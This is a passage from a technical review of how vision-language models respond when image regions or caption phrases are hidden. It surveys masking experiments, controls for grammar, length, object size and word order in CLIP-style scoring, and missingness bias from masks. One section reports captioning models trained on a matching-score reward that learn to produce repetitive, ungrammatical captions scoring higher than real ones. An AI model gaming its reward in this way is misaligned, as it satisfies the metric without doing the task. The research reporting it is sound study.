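All five models predicted words best with the complete image, worse without the phrase's region and worst without any image. Hiding the whole image raised the loss by up to 25 percent. A rise from 4 to 5 bits, for instance, halves the probability of the right words. The annotated region accounted for a fairly small part of the rise, which surprised Frank and colleagues, who had expected the models to depend mainly on the thing named. ViLBERT depended most on the image and VisualBERT least. VL-BERT's results differed from the others' for unclear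 reasons.

To measure how well a model can predict the words from text alone, Frank and colleagues tested BERT, which has no access to images, on the same phrases. Its loss was 7.44 bits, which fell to 5.39 after further training on the text of the web captions. This drop of 2.05 bits means the right words became about four times as probable, simply because the model had become familiar with how people write captions. Anyone comparing a vision-language model with ordinary BERT would have attributed this entire gain to the image.

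The five models did better than the caption-trained BERT when the image was available, so the image does help them, but they did worse than BERT without it. A model that had only lost the help of the image should do about as well as one that never had it, so some of the 25 percent rise probably comes from giving 36 copies of an average vector to a model that has always trained with real images. The difference between the complete-image loss and 5.39 bits is a more cautious estimate of what the image contributes.

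The effects were much smaller when text was hidden and the models predicted region classes. Hiding the matching phrase raised the loss by 0.5 to 3 percent, and hiding the whole caption raised it by 1 to 10 percent. These differences are statistically significant but small in practice. LXMERT was the least affected and ViLBERT again the most. The percentages for words and regions refer to different losses, so they can't be used to calculate exactly how many times more the image matters than the text, but the imbalance is too large to dismiss for that reason.

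### Why the text helped so little

Frank and colleagues tried several explanations for the imbalance. All five designs showed it, though architecture might explain some of the differences between models. LXMERT processes the regions in five separate layers before combining them with the words, which may be enough to solve the task without language, while ViLBERT has no such layers.

The training objective didn't explain it either. Frank and colleagues retrained UNITER to predict only the detector's most probable class instead of the probability of every class. Hiding the phrase then raised the loss by 1 percent and hiding the caption raised it by 4 percent, much as before.

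Starting from BERT might also have made the models too dependent on language skills they already had. But removing text had the same effect on versions that started from random weights, or that learned to predict regions before they were trained on any captions, although their losses differed. Leakage during training could also have been the cause, since a model that can recognize a hidden object from an overlapping box doesn't need the caption. In UNITER, it made no difference whether training hid many of these overlapping boxes, few or none, although other researchers had argued that hiding them would force a model to use language.

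The remaining possible explanation was the detector's labels. The annotators' noun was rarely the detector's first choice, but it was among the top three in 55 percent of cases and the top ten in 75 percent. Labels for people were especially unreliable, and 60 percent were wrong, usually because the detector chose another word for a person. If the caption uses "girl" but the training label is "woman", a model that predicts "girl" from the caption is marked wrong. Training on many such cases does little to teach a model to use the text.

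Noisy labels in the test can't explain this result, because removing the text still made almost no difference when Frank and colleagues scored the predictions against the annotators' nouns, even though the correct answer was in the caption. The same was true when they kept only cases in which the detector had been right. If noisy labels are the cause, they must have affected the model during training. Frank and colleagues suspect this, but they didn't train a model on clean labels to check. One reason to doubt it is that the word "girl" rules out nearly all of the 1,601 classes even when the detector labels the region "woman". The text should therefore still have helped, unless the rest of the image already made it clear that the region showed a person.

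### Guided masking: hiding the person who performs an action

Nouns are the easiest words to link to a region. In *Beyond Image-Text Matching*, Beňová, Košecká and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to verbs and called the method guided masking. They hid the verb in a caption such as "A person walking on a trail" and counted a prediction as correct if the verb was among the model's five most probable words, ignoring differences such as "walks" and "walking". They then hid either the region of the subject (the person walking) or the whole image.

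Most of the captions came from SVO-Probes, a dataset of short sentences built from a subject, a verb and an object. The dataset has no annotated regions, so Beňová and colleagues found the region whose detector label was closest in meaning to the subject, then replaced the vectors of that region and all regions touching it with zeros. The detector's labels for people are unreliable, so this must sometimes have hidden the wrong person.

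| Verb among the first five guesses, in percent | ViLBERT | LXMERT | UNITER | VisualBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete image | 73.9 | 74.6 | 74.4 | 74.3 |
| Subject hidden | 71.5 | 71.6 | 72.2 | 72.2 |
| Whole image hidden | 62.9 | 59.6 | 62.5 | 59.9 |

BERT alone reached 36.1 percent, 38 points below the vision-language models, and roughly two thirds of that gap remained when the image was hidden. The captions use words from the web captions that the models were trained on, so much of their advantage probably comes from the familiarity with captions that Frank and colleagues measured with their text-only control. Guided masking has no such control. On 10,345 captions of COCO photographs that people had written freely, BERT reached 58.5 percent and the four models 80 to 81 percent. Hiding the subject lowered the models' scores by 1 to 2 points, and hiding the whole image lowered them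 by 5 to 9.

Beňová and colleagues conclude that these models understand verbs better than matching tests had suggested. In those tests, a model must classify whether a caption matches an image, which either fits the caption or shows a different action. The four models were right only about 45 to 47 percent of the time, worse than guessing, because about two thirds of the pairs were mismatches and the models tend to answer "match". If both kinds of pair count equally, the accuracy is 57 to 59 percent, which is poor but better than chance. Guided masking is also an easier test, because a model that lists both "walking" and "running" among its five guesses is correct for either photograph without having distinguished them.

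The matching results deserve more attention than they get in the study, because they show how hiding a region affects a cross-encoder's match decision. The table below gives the share of pairs that each model accepted as a match, calculated from the published accuracies. The number before the slash is for images that show the action in the caption, and the number after it is for images that show a different action.

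| Accepted as a match, in percent | Complete image | Subject hidden | Whole image hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT | 95.4 / 79.1 | 63.4 / 47.0 | 8.3 / 5.3 |
| LXMERT | 95.5 / 81.2 | 86.5 / 72.8 | 45.5 / 39.6 |
| UNITER | 94.5 / 77.3 | 95.6 / 82.5 | 85.2 / 78.8 |
| VisualBERT | 94.4 / 77.4 | 91.6 / 77.1 | 40.3 / 32.3 |

Hiding the subject lowered ViLBERT's acceptance of both correct and incorrect captions by 32 points. The difference between the two acceptance rates, which is the part that depends on the verb, stayed at about 16 points, so the drop for correct captions is not strong evidence that the model checks the verb against the person. For the other models, the difference shrank by 1 to 4 points. Guided masking and matching therefore both indicate that the subject's region matters little for the verb, even though they give very different impressions of how good the models are.

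When the whole image was hidden, ViLBERT rejected nearly all pairs, while UNITER still accepted more than three quarters of them. The models have similar training, so the response to an empty image seems to be largely specific to each model.

### Tests of newer models

The models in both studies are from 2019 and 2020, and their reliance on a separate object detector is now unusual. As of December 2026, no study appears to have repeated the word-prediction test on current models with annotated phrases and regions. *Visual-Redundancy-Controlled Parallel Decoding for Diffusion-Based Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and Meng, 2026) comes closest. Its model writes by filling in masked words in any order, and the study masked words in pairs of Flickr30k Entities phrases. The model attended to more similar parts of the image for two words of the same phrase than for words of different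 phrases, with a difference of 0.148 on a scale from 0 to 1. With an unrelated photograph, the difference was still 0.073, so about half of it didn't depend on the content of the image. The study didn't hide any regions, so it doesn't show whether the predictions needed them.

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, hid image regions using COCO outlines that people had drawn and a later procedure had corrected. They asked LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5 to list the objects in an image. These models cut an image into small patches and pass a vector for each patch to a language model. Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced the vectors of the patches that showed the object with an average vector, as *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) had done. They left out objects that a model still reported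 after an editing program had erased them from the photograph, since the model could evidently guess those from the scene.

| Object named correctly, in percent | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | InternVL3.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete image | 58.1 | 65.3 | 83.3 |
| Object hidden except for its edge | 55.3 | 65.5 | 81.9 |
| Object hidden | 19.4 | 31.4 | 33.2 |
| Object and a narrow border hidden | 11.3 | 15.1 | 23.7 |
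| About as many random patches hidden | 56.6 | 63.9 | 83.1 |

Hiding a similar number of random patches had almost no effect (last row), so the drop came from losing the object. The 2021 study lacked this control. Leakage also depended strongly on the exact outline of the hidden region. Leaving a rim one patch wide visible kept accuracy nearly intact, while hiding one more layer of patches around the object lowered accuracy by another 8 to 16 points. Some information probably survived even then, because the image encoder mixes information between patches before they are hidden. The effects are much larger than those in the 2021 study, but here the model had no caption from which to guess the object.

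When an experimenter hides an object by editing the photograph itself, the object's outline can still reveal it. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) asked seven models whether images contained an object that was in fact there. On the benchmark POPE, the models answered "yes" 96 percent of the time on average. This fell to 82 percent when Lan and colleagues blackened only the object's own pixels, leaving a black silhouette, and to 62 percent when they blackened the whole box around it. The box also hides more of the surroundings, so the silhouette may not account for the entire difference. Software located the objects here, and any it missed could explain a few of the "yes" answers.

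Studies of matching scores have so far used the human annotations of Flickr30k Entities to check which image regions the score is attributed to, rather than to choose regions to hide. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) used CLIP's gradients, which describe how the score responds to tiny changes of the input, to divide the score among pairs of words and image patches. For about 8,000 annotated phrases, the patch with the largest share lay inside the human box 72 percent of the time. This suggests that CLIP often connects a phrase with the right place. However, four other ways of dividing the same model's score gave between 23 and 51 percent, so the figure depends as much on the method as on CLIP. *ProtoLIP* (Zhu, Faust and colleagues, 2026) reports 30 percent for SigLIP, another contrastive encoder, and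 the same caution applies. Hiding the annotated boxes and recording the change in cosine would be a more direct test.

There is also new evidence on whether text helps a model recognize a region. Frank and colleagues had recommended training models on tasks that need this, such as finding objects named in a text. Grounding DINO is a detector of that kind, which draws boxes around the objects that match a user's list of names. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Omission*, removed an annotated object's name from the text inside the detector and checked whether the detector then mislabeled the object. In one photograph, a vase became a "bowl" when the list didn't include "vase". As a control, they removed the name of something that wasn't in the image. The detector couldn't give the object's own name as an answer in either case, so any difference had to come from how the text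 affected the processing of the image.

Removing the object's own name made a wrong label 15.84 percentage points more likely than removing the name of an object not in the image. The words therefore clearly change how Grounding DINO represents a region. This result is consistent with the older models having ignored the text because using it did not help them in training, although Grounding DINO differs from them in many other ways.

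## Caption tests that separate grammar, number of objects and object size

Deleting "a motorcycle" from "A man rides a motorcycle on a road" shortens the caption, reduces the number of objects it names from three to two, and leaves the odd sentence "A man rides on a road". An experimenter can measure how much each of these changes affects the matching score by writing captions that differ in only one of them.

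### Naming one, two or three objects

*An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics* (Ahmadi and Agrawal, 2023) separately tests how grammar, number of objects and object size affect three metrics that grade captions by how well they match an image. CLIPScore is the rescaled cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and the caption. PAC-S uses a similar cosine from a version of CLIP with additional training. UMIC uses the cross-encoder UNITER, further trained to tell human-written captions from deliberately damaged ones.

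Ahmadi and Agrawal took 19,412 COCO photographs with at least three labelled objects, picked three objects at random in each, and put the objects' names into a template. For a baseball photograph, the captions were "There is a person", "There is a person and a sports ball" and "There is a person, a sports ball and a baseball bat". All three are true and grammatical. They then shuffled the words of each caption, which removed the grammar without changing the length.

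| Average score | One object | Two objects | Three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore, intact caption | 0.449 | 0.512 | 0.561 |
| CLIPScore, shuffled caption | 0.445 | 0.499 | 0.540 |
| UMIC, intact caption | 0.205 | 0.212 | 0.195 |
| UMIC, shuffled caption | 0.139 | 0.148 | 0.169 |
| PAC-S, intact caption | 0.500 | 0.540 | 0.578 |
| PAC-S, shuffled caption | 0.503 | 0.541 | 0.576 |

Each metric's scores are rescaled so that its lowest value in the experiment is 0 and its highest is 1. Two changes in the same metric can therefore be compared, but a CLIPScore of 0.5 cannot be compared with a UMIC score of 0.5.

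Dropping the third object from the caption lowers CLIPScore by 0.049, from 0.561 to 0.512, while shuffling the words of the three-object caption lowers it by only 0.021. For PAC-S, the drops are 0.038 and 0.002. But dropping the third object raises UMIC by 0.017, and shuffling the words lowers it by 0.026.

An ordinary deletion often removes an object and breaks the grammar, so it resembles going from the intact three-object caption to the shuffled two-object one. That change lowers CLIPScore by 0.062 and UMIC by 0.047. Scoring the intact two-object caption as an intermediate step separates the two effects. CLIPScore loses 0.049 with the object and another 0.013 with the grammar, while UMIC gains 0.017 from losing the object and then loses 0.064 with the grammar. An experimenter who saw only the totals would probably conclude that both metrics rely on the missing object, which is wrong for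 UMIC.

This table makes it easier to believe the weak correlation that Cafagna and colleagues found between grammaticality and CLIP's preferences. But ruling out grammar as the explanation for CLIP's preferences doesn't rule it out for every model, so a model like UMIC still needs the check.

UMIC's scores for shuffled captions rise from 0.139 to 0.169 as the number of objects grows, so it does respond to objects. Intact captions seem to cancel this effect, perhaps because a bare list of three objects is less like the human-written captions that UMIC was trained to favour.

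### More objects or just more words

Template captions that name more objects are also longer, and length may matter by itself. *Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models* (Castro, Ignat and Mihalcea, 2023) reports that CLIP gives higher scores to sentences of average length, and "There is a person" is unusually short.

Another of Ahmadi and Agrawal's tests keeps caption length roughly constant. They turned 23,841 questions about colours, numbers, times and brands, with their correct answers, into captions, then replaced each answer with either an object from the image or a random answer. For a photograph containing a giraffe, "The color of the grass is brown" became "The color of the grass is giraffe". CLIPScore gave this nonsensical caption 0.736 and the correct one 0.405. Across all questions, captions with an object from the image averaged 0.526, correct captions 0.501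 and captions with a random answer 0.458. Length can't explain the gap of 0.068 between the two kinds of replacement, and both usually make the caption absurd. UMIC also scored captions with an object from the image higher than those with a random answer, by 0.079, but it scored correct captions much higher than either.

So CLIP does give higher scores to captions that mention things in the picture. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) offers a possible reason. It found that the more objects an image contains, the farther the image's vector lies from the vector for any one object's label. Images with more than six to eight objects were about as close to the labels as images of random noise.

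A simplified calculation shows how this could produce the effect of naming more objects. Suppose each object has its own vector of length 1, the vectors are at right angles, and CLIP represents an image or caption by adding up the vectors of its objects. For an image with n objects and a caption that names m of them, the cosine is

cos = m / (√m · √n) = √(m/n)

With three objects in the image, the calculated score is 0.58 for a caption that names one, 0.82 for two and 1 for all three. The second increase is 77 percent as large as the first. In the table, CLIPScore rises by 0.063 and then by 0.049, so its second increase is 78 percent as large. The close match may well be coincidence, since the figure for PAC-S is 95 percent and real object vectors are not at right angles. But the calculation shows that a model can score longer lists higher without a separate bias toward length.

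CLIP's preference for captions that name more of the objects in an image may not be a fault. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) argues that captions naming only one of several objects are an unfair test, because CLIP learned to find the caption that best fits the whole image. A caption that correctly names three objects does describe the image more completely than one that names a single object. Removing any true noun phrase should therefore lower CLIP's score a little, so the drop is informative mainly when compared with the drop for other phrases.

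### What shuffling damages

Ahmadi and Agrawal also shuffled the words in 214,354 captions made from questions and their correct answers. CLIPScore failed to rank the intact caption above the shuffled one in 34.32 percent of cases, UMIC in 9.18 percent and PAC-S in 43.05 percent. The paper's sentence on PAC-S describes its figure as the share of correct rankings, but the context indicates an error rate. Random choice would fail 50 percent of the time, so CLIP is somewhat sensitive to word order, though much less than UMIC.

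Shuffling a caption breaks its grammar, but it also moves nouns to other positions and can split "sports ball" or "baseball bat" into words that name something else. Shuffling lowers CLIPScore by 0.004 with one object and by 0.021 with three, which would make sense if broken object names caused part of the drop. The effect of bad grammar alone may therefore be even smaller than the drops in the table.

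Keeping only the nouns is another way to remove the grammar. He, Trott and Khosla (2025) compared this with scrambling in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*. They measured alignment rather than a matching score, using vision models and language models that had been trained separately, with no image-caption pairs. Alignment was how well a linear formula could predict one model's vectors from the other's, calculated as the average correlation between predicted and actual values over 1,000 COCO images.

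When He and colleagues predicted image vectors from caption vectors, neither reducing the captions to nouns nor scrambling their word order lowered the alignment. When they predicted caption vectors from image vectors, keeping only the nouns lowered it moderately and scrambling lowered it most. They conclude that nouns and verbs carry most of the meaning that links text to images, and that word order matters more when predicting language from vision.

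The second result could also come from the scrambling itself, because in that direction the vector to be predicted is that of the scrambled caption. A language model's vector for a scrambled sentence probably reflects how the sentence was scrambled, which can't be predicted from an image. The first direction avoids this problem, and in that direction a list of nouns was about as useful as a sentence. CLIP learned from matched pairs, so none of these results transfer directly to its scores.

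### Captions optimized for a high score

If a model relies mainly on nouns, a search for the highest-scoring caption should find text with many nouns and little grammar. In *Probing Cross-modal Semantics Alignment Capability from the Textual Perspective*, Ma, Zong and colleagues (2022) searched for the highest-scoring captions for CLIP and four cross-encoders (UNITER, LXMERT, ViLBERT and ROSITA). ROSITA, like UNITER, processes words and image regions in one network.

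They first trained a captioning model on COCO in the usual way, then continued its training with a matching score as the reward. For each image, the captioner wrote one caption by always choosing the most probable next word and another by sampling words according to their probabilities. Training made the sampled caption more probable if it had the higher matching score and less probable otherwise. After 20 passes through the training images, each captioner's matching scores had risen, for example from 27.8 to 32.1 for CLIP and from 71.6 to 90.4 for UNITER, which uses a different scale.

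The captions had become unreadable. With UNITER's score as the reward, the caption for a parked motorcycle was "a motorcycle bike motorcycle bike motorcycle bike". The table shows averages over 5,000 test images. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the words. A value of 7.4 means that predicting the next word was, on average, as hard as choosing among 7.4 equally likely words. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

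| Score used as reward | Perplexity | Words | Nouns | Nouns per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 7.4 | 9.5 | 3.4 | 36 |
| CLIP | 131.2 | 19.7 | 8.7 | 44 |
| LXMERT | 176.6 | 19.0 | 7.2 | 38 |
| ViLBERT | 174.8 | 20.0 | 6.8 | 34 |
| ROSITA | 505.2 | 19.9 | 6.6 | 33 |
| UNITER | 134.6 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 48 |

Ma and colleagues emphasize that the captions for every model except UNITER contain more nouns than ordinary captions, but much of the increase comes from length. Captions for ViLBERT and ROSITA have twice as many nouns as ordinary ones because they have twice as many words, and the proportion of nouns is slightly lower. Only the captions for CLIP and UNITER have clearly more nouns per word. LXMERT's captions also repeat many of their nouns. They contain 3.2 different nouns on average, as many as ordinary captions.

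Two further tests with the same models better separate the effects of nouns and grammar. Replacing the nouns in ordinary captions with wrong ones lowered the scores sharply, while replacing all the other words with random ones had little effect. Ma and colleagues also moved the nouns of ordinary captions into ungrammatical templates. For UNITER, "a man riding a horse in a field" became "a man of the horse field". The average score rose for every model, from 71.6 to 80.5 for UNITER and from 27.8 to 28.6 for CLIP.

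UMIC penalizes bad grammar, including shuffled words, probably because of its additional training on damaged captions and not because it is a cross-encoder. UNITER, the cross-encoder it is based on, gives ungrammatical captions higher scores if they follow the right pattern. An experimenter therefore can't predict from a model's design whether grammar will affect its scores.

The additional training doesn't protect UMIC against every kind of bad text. In *Cobra Effect in Reference-Free Image Captioning Metrics*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated the reward experiment with UMIC, CLIPScore and three other metrics, and again got repetitive captions, such as one for UMIC that ended "with a white ball with a white ball". They then tested whether each metric would pick a human-written caption from five human-written and five flawed ones, where a random pick would succeed half the time. CLIPScore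 scored 55.2 percent and UMIC only 31.3 percent, so UMIC usually picked a flawed caption, although it nearly always rejects shuffled ones.

Retraining CLIP with the flawed captions as negative examples raised its result to 96.6 percent, which shows that a contrastive encoder can learn to penalize badly formed text. The retrained version may not handle all bad grammar, because the test contains much the same kind of flaw as the retraining. Grammar controls therefore have to be repeated for each version of a model, using the kind of damage that deletion causes rather than shuffling or repetition.

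### When the text gives away the answer

Grammar can also make a model appear to use an image more than it does. Many benchmarks ask a model to choose between a true caption and a slightly altered false one. If the alteration makes the sentence odd, a model can pick the true caption without using the image. In *SUGARCREPE*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found false captions such as "The grass is eating the horse" in existing benchmarks. They also tested two text-only models, one that rates how plausible a statement is and one that rates its grammar. By choosing the caption with the higher rating, these models beat the best of 17 CLIP models on nine of ten benchmark tasks.

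The new benchmark, SugarCrepe, removes this advantage. Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write more natural false captions and checked by hand that they were false. They then calculated two gaps for each pair of captions:

plausibility gap = plausibility of the true caption − plausibility of the false caption

grammar gap = grammar rating of the true caption − grammar rating of the false caption

Each pair of captions can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its plausibility gap and its grammar gap. Hsieh and colleagues divided this plane into small squares and matched each square with the one on the opposite side of the origin, where both gaps have the opposite sign. They then randomly discarded pairs from the fuller square until both held the same number. As a result, for every pair in which the true caption is more plausible and grammatical, the final set contains one in which the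 false caption has about the same advantage. On the remaining 7,512 pairs, the text-only models were right about 50 percent of the time, which is chance level.

The filter balances only these two ratings. In one part of SugarCrepe, the false caption adds an object that isn't in the image, so a rule that always picked the shorter caption would do very well. CLIP ViT-B/32, one of the original models, picked the true caption for 77 percent of these pairs. Together with the template captions, this helps separate the effect of length from that of content. CLIP's score rises when a longer caption adds something that is in the image, and it usually falls when the addition is false.

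When the false caption instead replaced an object with one not in the image, the same model was right 91 percent of the time. Replacement both removes a match and adds a mismatch, so it should be easier to detect. When the false caption swapped two objects, accuracy was only 61 percent. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) similarly reports that CLIP-style models recognize objects better than they distinguish who does what to whom.

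SugarCrepe's filter would be hard to apply to noun-phrase removal because deletions rarely improve a caption's grammar, so few would balance the ones that damage it. An experimenter could instead compare two deletions from the same caption, one that removes an entity and one that doesn't, chosen so that both lower the grammaticality score by about the same amount.

### Edits that keep the meaning

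A model may also lower its score for almost any edit. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) tested this by replacing words without changing the meaning, for example "next to" with "near" in a caption about a cutting board and a pan. In CLIP ViT-B/32, the average cosine similarity between image and caption was 0.234 for the original captions, 0.229 after these harmless replacements, and 0.226 after replacements that made the caption false. The drop for captions that stayed true was therefore more than half as large as the drop for false ones.

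These replacements changed attributes and relations, not nouns, and the drops are small compared with the 0.0227 drop that Go and colleagues measured in another CLIP model when they replaced a noun with a nonsense word. For ordinary CLIP, a general tendency to score edited captions lower is therefore unlikely to explain the effect of losing a noun.

Models trained on false captions can give a lower score to any edited caption, even one that keeps its meaning. DAC-LLM gave the original captions an average score of 0.160, the false ones 0.134 and the harmless rewordings 0.131. Because it penalized a synonym slightly more than an error, a drop after a deletion would be very little evidence that the model relied on the deleted phrase. Kamath and colleagues explain that every small edit in this kind of training makes the caption false, so a model can do well by detecting edits. Adding harmless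 edits to CLIP's training largely solved the problem, with average scores of 0.232 for the originals, 0.231 for rewordings and 0.220 for false captions.

### Larger objects

The effect of removing a phrase also depends on the object it names. Ahmadi and Agrawal chose one large and one small object in each of 24,610 images and wrote a caption for each object, such as "There is a pizza" and "There is a knife".

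| Average score | CLIPScore | UMIC | PAC-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large object | 0.434 | 0.232 | 0.580 |
| Small object | 0.396 | 0.317 | 0.492 |
| Large object, shuffled | 0.436 | 0.170 | 0.590 |
| Small object, shuffled | 0.390 | 0.205 | 0.495 |

CLIPScore and PAC-S were higher for the large object, and shuffling made almost no difference. UMIC was higher for the small one. The images were not masked, so mask size can't explain these differences in score.

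The two objects still differ in more than size. Ahmadi and Agrawal acknowledge that they didn't control for how noticeable the objects are, and a large object is usually more prominent. The captions also contain different nouns. UMIC may give "knife" a higher score than "pizza" whatever the image shows. Scoring both captions with unrelated images would show whether it does.

Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP Under the Microscope*, controlled the scene better by using 3D software to render images of several objects, with one larger than the rest. They compared the vector of each image with the vectors of images showing a single object. For images of four objects, the closest match was the image of the large object in 65 percent of cases for OpenAI's CLIP and in 60 to 87 percent for the other models tested. If size didn't matter, the large object would be the closest match in 25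 percent of cases. They also compared COCO photographs with object names, and the largest of four objects was the closest match in 51 percent of cases for OpenAI's CLIP.

An object's position in the image also affects how strongly CLIP represents it. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) broke image vectors down into weighted concepts and found that "dog" was no longer among the main concepts after the dog moved from the centre to the edge. The examples in *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) suggest that competition between objects matters too, since CLIP barely responds to a person when a plane, motorcycle or bus dominates the picture. So if removing "a man" from the motorcycle caption changes the score less than removing "a motorcycle", this may be only because the man is smaller or less central.

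### Earlier words

Order of mention has a similar effect in text. Abbasi and colleagues compared captions listing four objects with captions naming just one, and checked which single object was closest. For OpenAI's CLIP, the first object was closest in 50 percent of cases, and the other three in 21, 14 and 7 percent. The first object's advantage was smaller in natural captions from COCO, where its share was 35 percent and the other three had 20 to 22 percent each.

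Ahmadi and Agrawal's example first removes the last object in the list, where an object probably affects CLIPScore least. Removing the first of the three objects instead might well have lowered the score by more than 0.049.

In a sample of 200,000 image-caption pairs from LAION, a collection used to train several CLIP models, Abbasi and colleagues found that captions tend to mention the largest object early. Deleting the first noun phrase in an ablation study will therefore often delete the name of the largest object. They suggest that this ordering, combined with the image encoder's bias toward large objects, gives CLIP's text encoder its bias toward early words. That bias grew during training, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

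The order in which captions mention objects can greatly affect matching. Abbasi and colleagues had models choose between a true caption and one in which an object was replaced by an absent one. On COCO, OpenAI's CLIP chose correctly 63.5 percent of the time when the largest object and the absent object came first in their respective captions, but only 26.4 percent when they came last. Ignoring the end of a caption should not lower accuracy below 50 percent, so GPT-4o's rewriting of the captions may also have changed something else. With rendered images and captions that simply listed objects, accuracy fell from 99.6 to 52.2 percent, about what ignoring the last object would produce.

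Wu and Albreiki (2026), in *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models*, separated the position of words from their importance. They cut each caption into segments, kept one, filled the rest of the input with padding tokens, and moved the segment through all positions. In Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP for long captions, the right image ranked first for 58 percent of captions when the first segment was at the beginning of the input, and for 28 percent when the same segment was at the end. The effect was weaker with ordinary CLIP and short COCO captions, even though the segments moved across the whole input window, which is much longer than a COCO caption. Moving a phrase by only five words should therefore matter less.

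Replacing deleted words with filler can itself affect results, because filler at the beginning of a caption pushes the other words back. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) found that adding "This is a photo." one to five times before a caption made several CLIP-style models worse at finding the right image, although the sentence is true and removes nothing from the caption.

### Controls for removing a phrase

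These results suggest four controls for textual ablation. None of the experiments above combines them all.

| Control | Caption before | Caption after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a phrase that names no entity | A man rides a motorcycle on a road right now | A man rides a motorcycle on a road |
| Replace the noun phrase with "something" | A man rides a motorcycle on a road | A man rides something on a road |
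| Move the phrase, then remove it | A motorcycle carries a man on a road | A man on a road |
| Score without the matching image | A man rides a motorcycle on a road | A man rides a road |

Removing a two-word phrase that names no entity shows how much the match score drops just because the caption is two words shorter. "Right now" is as long as "a motorcycle" but carries little information, because nearly every photograph shows something happening right now. Experimenters should remove each phrase from the same longer caption and compare the drops. Captions rarely contain suitable phrases, so experimenters usually have to add them. They should also vary where the added phrase appears, since late words count less in CLIP.

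Replacing "a motorcycle" with "something", or "a man" with "someone", keeps the sentence grammatical and nearly as long. It also keeps the caption true, whereas a wrong noun would add a mismatch with the image. If the score falls as much as it does after the deletion, the drop can be explained without broken grammar. These replacement words may be unusual in captions, which could lower the score a little. Comparing the result with the score for a nonsense word or a broader true term such as "a vehicle" would help check for this.

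Moving the phrase shows whether its effect depends on its position. In "A motorcycle carries a man on a road", the motorcycle comes first, and removing it together with the verb leaves "A man on a road", which is grammatical. Averaging the drop over several word orders compares phrases more fairly than using only the original order, in which the man always has the advantage of coming first.

The last control asks how much of the drop occurs without the matching image. Ratings from a text-only model, like those used for SugarCrepe, show whether the deletion made the caption less plausible or less grammatical, but not how the tested model responds to that. For this, the experimenter can score both captions with many unrelated images. If c is the original caption, c′ the shortened one and I the matching image, the adjusted drop is

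[s(c, I) − s(c′, I)] − average over unrelated images J of [s(c, J) − s(c′, J)]

Suppose deleting a noun phrase lowers the caption's cosine similarity by 0.03 with the matching photograph and by 0.01 with unrelated ones. Subtracting the 0.01, which isn't specific to the matching image, leaves an adjusted drop of 0.02. This subtraction removes the effects of grammar and length if they are the same for all images. But deleting "a motorcycle" should raise the score for a photograph without one, because the caption loses a false claim. The adjusted drop therefore combines how much the phrase raises the score for its own image with how much it lowers the score for others. Replacing the phrase with "something" helps separate the two.

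This control takes almost no compute with a contrastive encoder. If all vectors are first scaled to length 1, the average cosine between a caption and many images equals the dot product of the caption's vector and the average image vector, which has to be calculated only once. A cross-encoder has to process every caption with every unrelated image, so it may be practical to use only a few dozen images per caption.

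## How a mask can change a score by itself

If the matching score falls after a grey rectangle covers the motorcycle, the rectangle itself may have caused some of the fall. This effect is called missingness bias. The clearest demonstrations come from two studies of image classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. Neither study tested caption matching, but CLIP's image encoders have the same basic designs as these classifiers. The bias is also easier to recognize in a classifier, because a label unrelated to the picture is plainly wrong, while a fall in cosine from 0.26 to 0.22 looks the same whatever caused it.

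### Labels that fit the mask

Jain and colleagues compared two classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the whole image and so needs a value for every pixel. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each into a vector. The researchers removed patches in random order, or started with those that seemed most or least important for the label. They painted the removed patches black for ResNet-50 and left them out of the input for ViT-S.

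One example is a photograph of a flatworm, which ResNet-50 and ViT-S both labelled correctly when it was complete. ResNet-50 mislabelled it under all three masks, each of which removed different patches. With random patches blacked out, it predicted "crossword puzzle", which the scattered black squares resemble. With the other two masks, it predicted "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling". ViT-S still predicted "flatworm" for two of the masks and "sea slug" for the third.

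The same thing happened across 10,000 images. With half of each image blacked out at random, ResNet-50's answers were concentrated on a few labels, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". With a quarter blacked out, its answers already had little to do with the image. It also changed its answers quickly when the least important patches were blacked out first. If hiding unimportant regions changes the output about as much as hiding important ones, an ablation experiment can't show which regions the model relies on.

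Jain and colleagues confirmed this with LIME, a method that hides many random combinations of regions and fits a linear model to estimate how much each region matters. Hiding the regions that LIME ranked highest changed ResNet-50's answers about as fast as hiding random regions. When they repeated LIME with eight different fill colours, the rankings agreed hardly more than random rankings would.

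The closest they came to a caption experiment was a test on 21,634 COCO photographs containing people. The networks listed the objects in each photograph before and after the people were removed, and ViT-S's list of the other objects changed less than ResNet-50's. Some changes may have been reasonable, since an object is more likely to be a tennis racket if a person is holding it.

### Why dropping patches differs from painting them

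A vision transformer turns a blacked-out patch into a vector, as it does any other patch, and that vector can affect the vectors of the visible patches. The experimenter can prevent this by deleting the vectors of the hidden patches before the first layer that combines patches. The network still works because it doesn't need a vector for every position, and the remaining vectors keep the information about where they belong in the image. If a box covers only part of a patch, Jain and colleagues drop the whole patch, which hides slightly more than the box.

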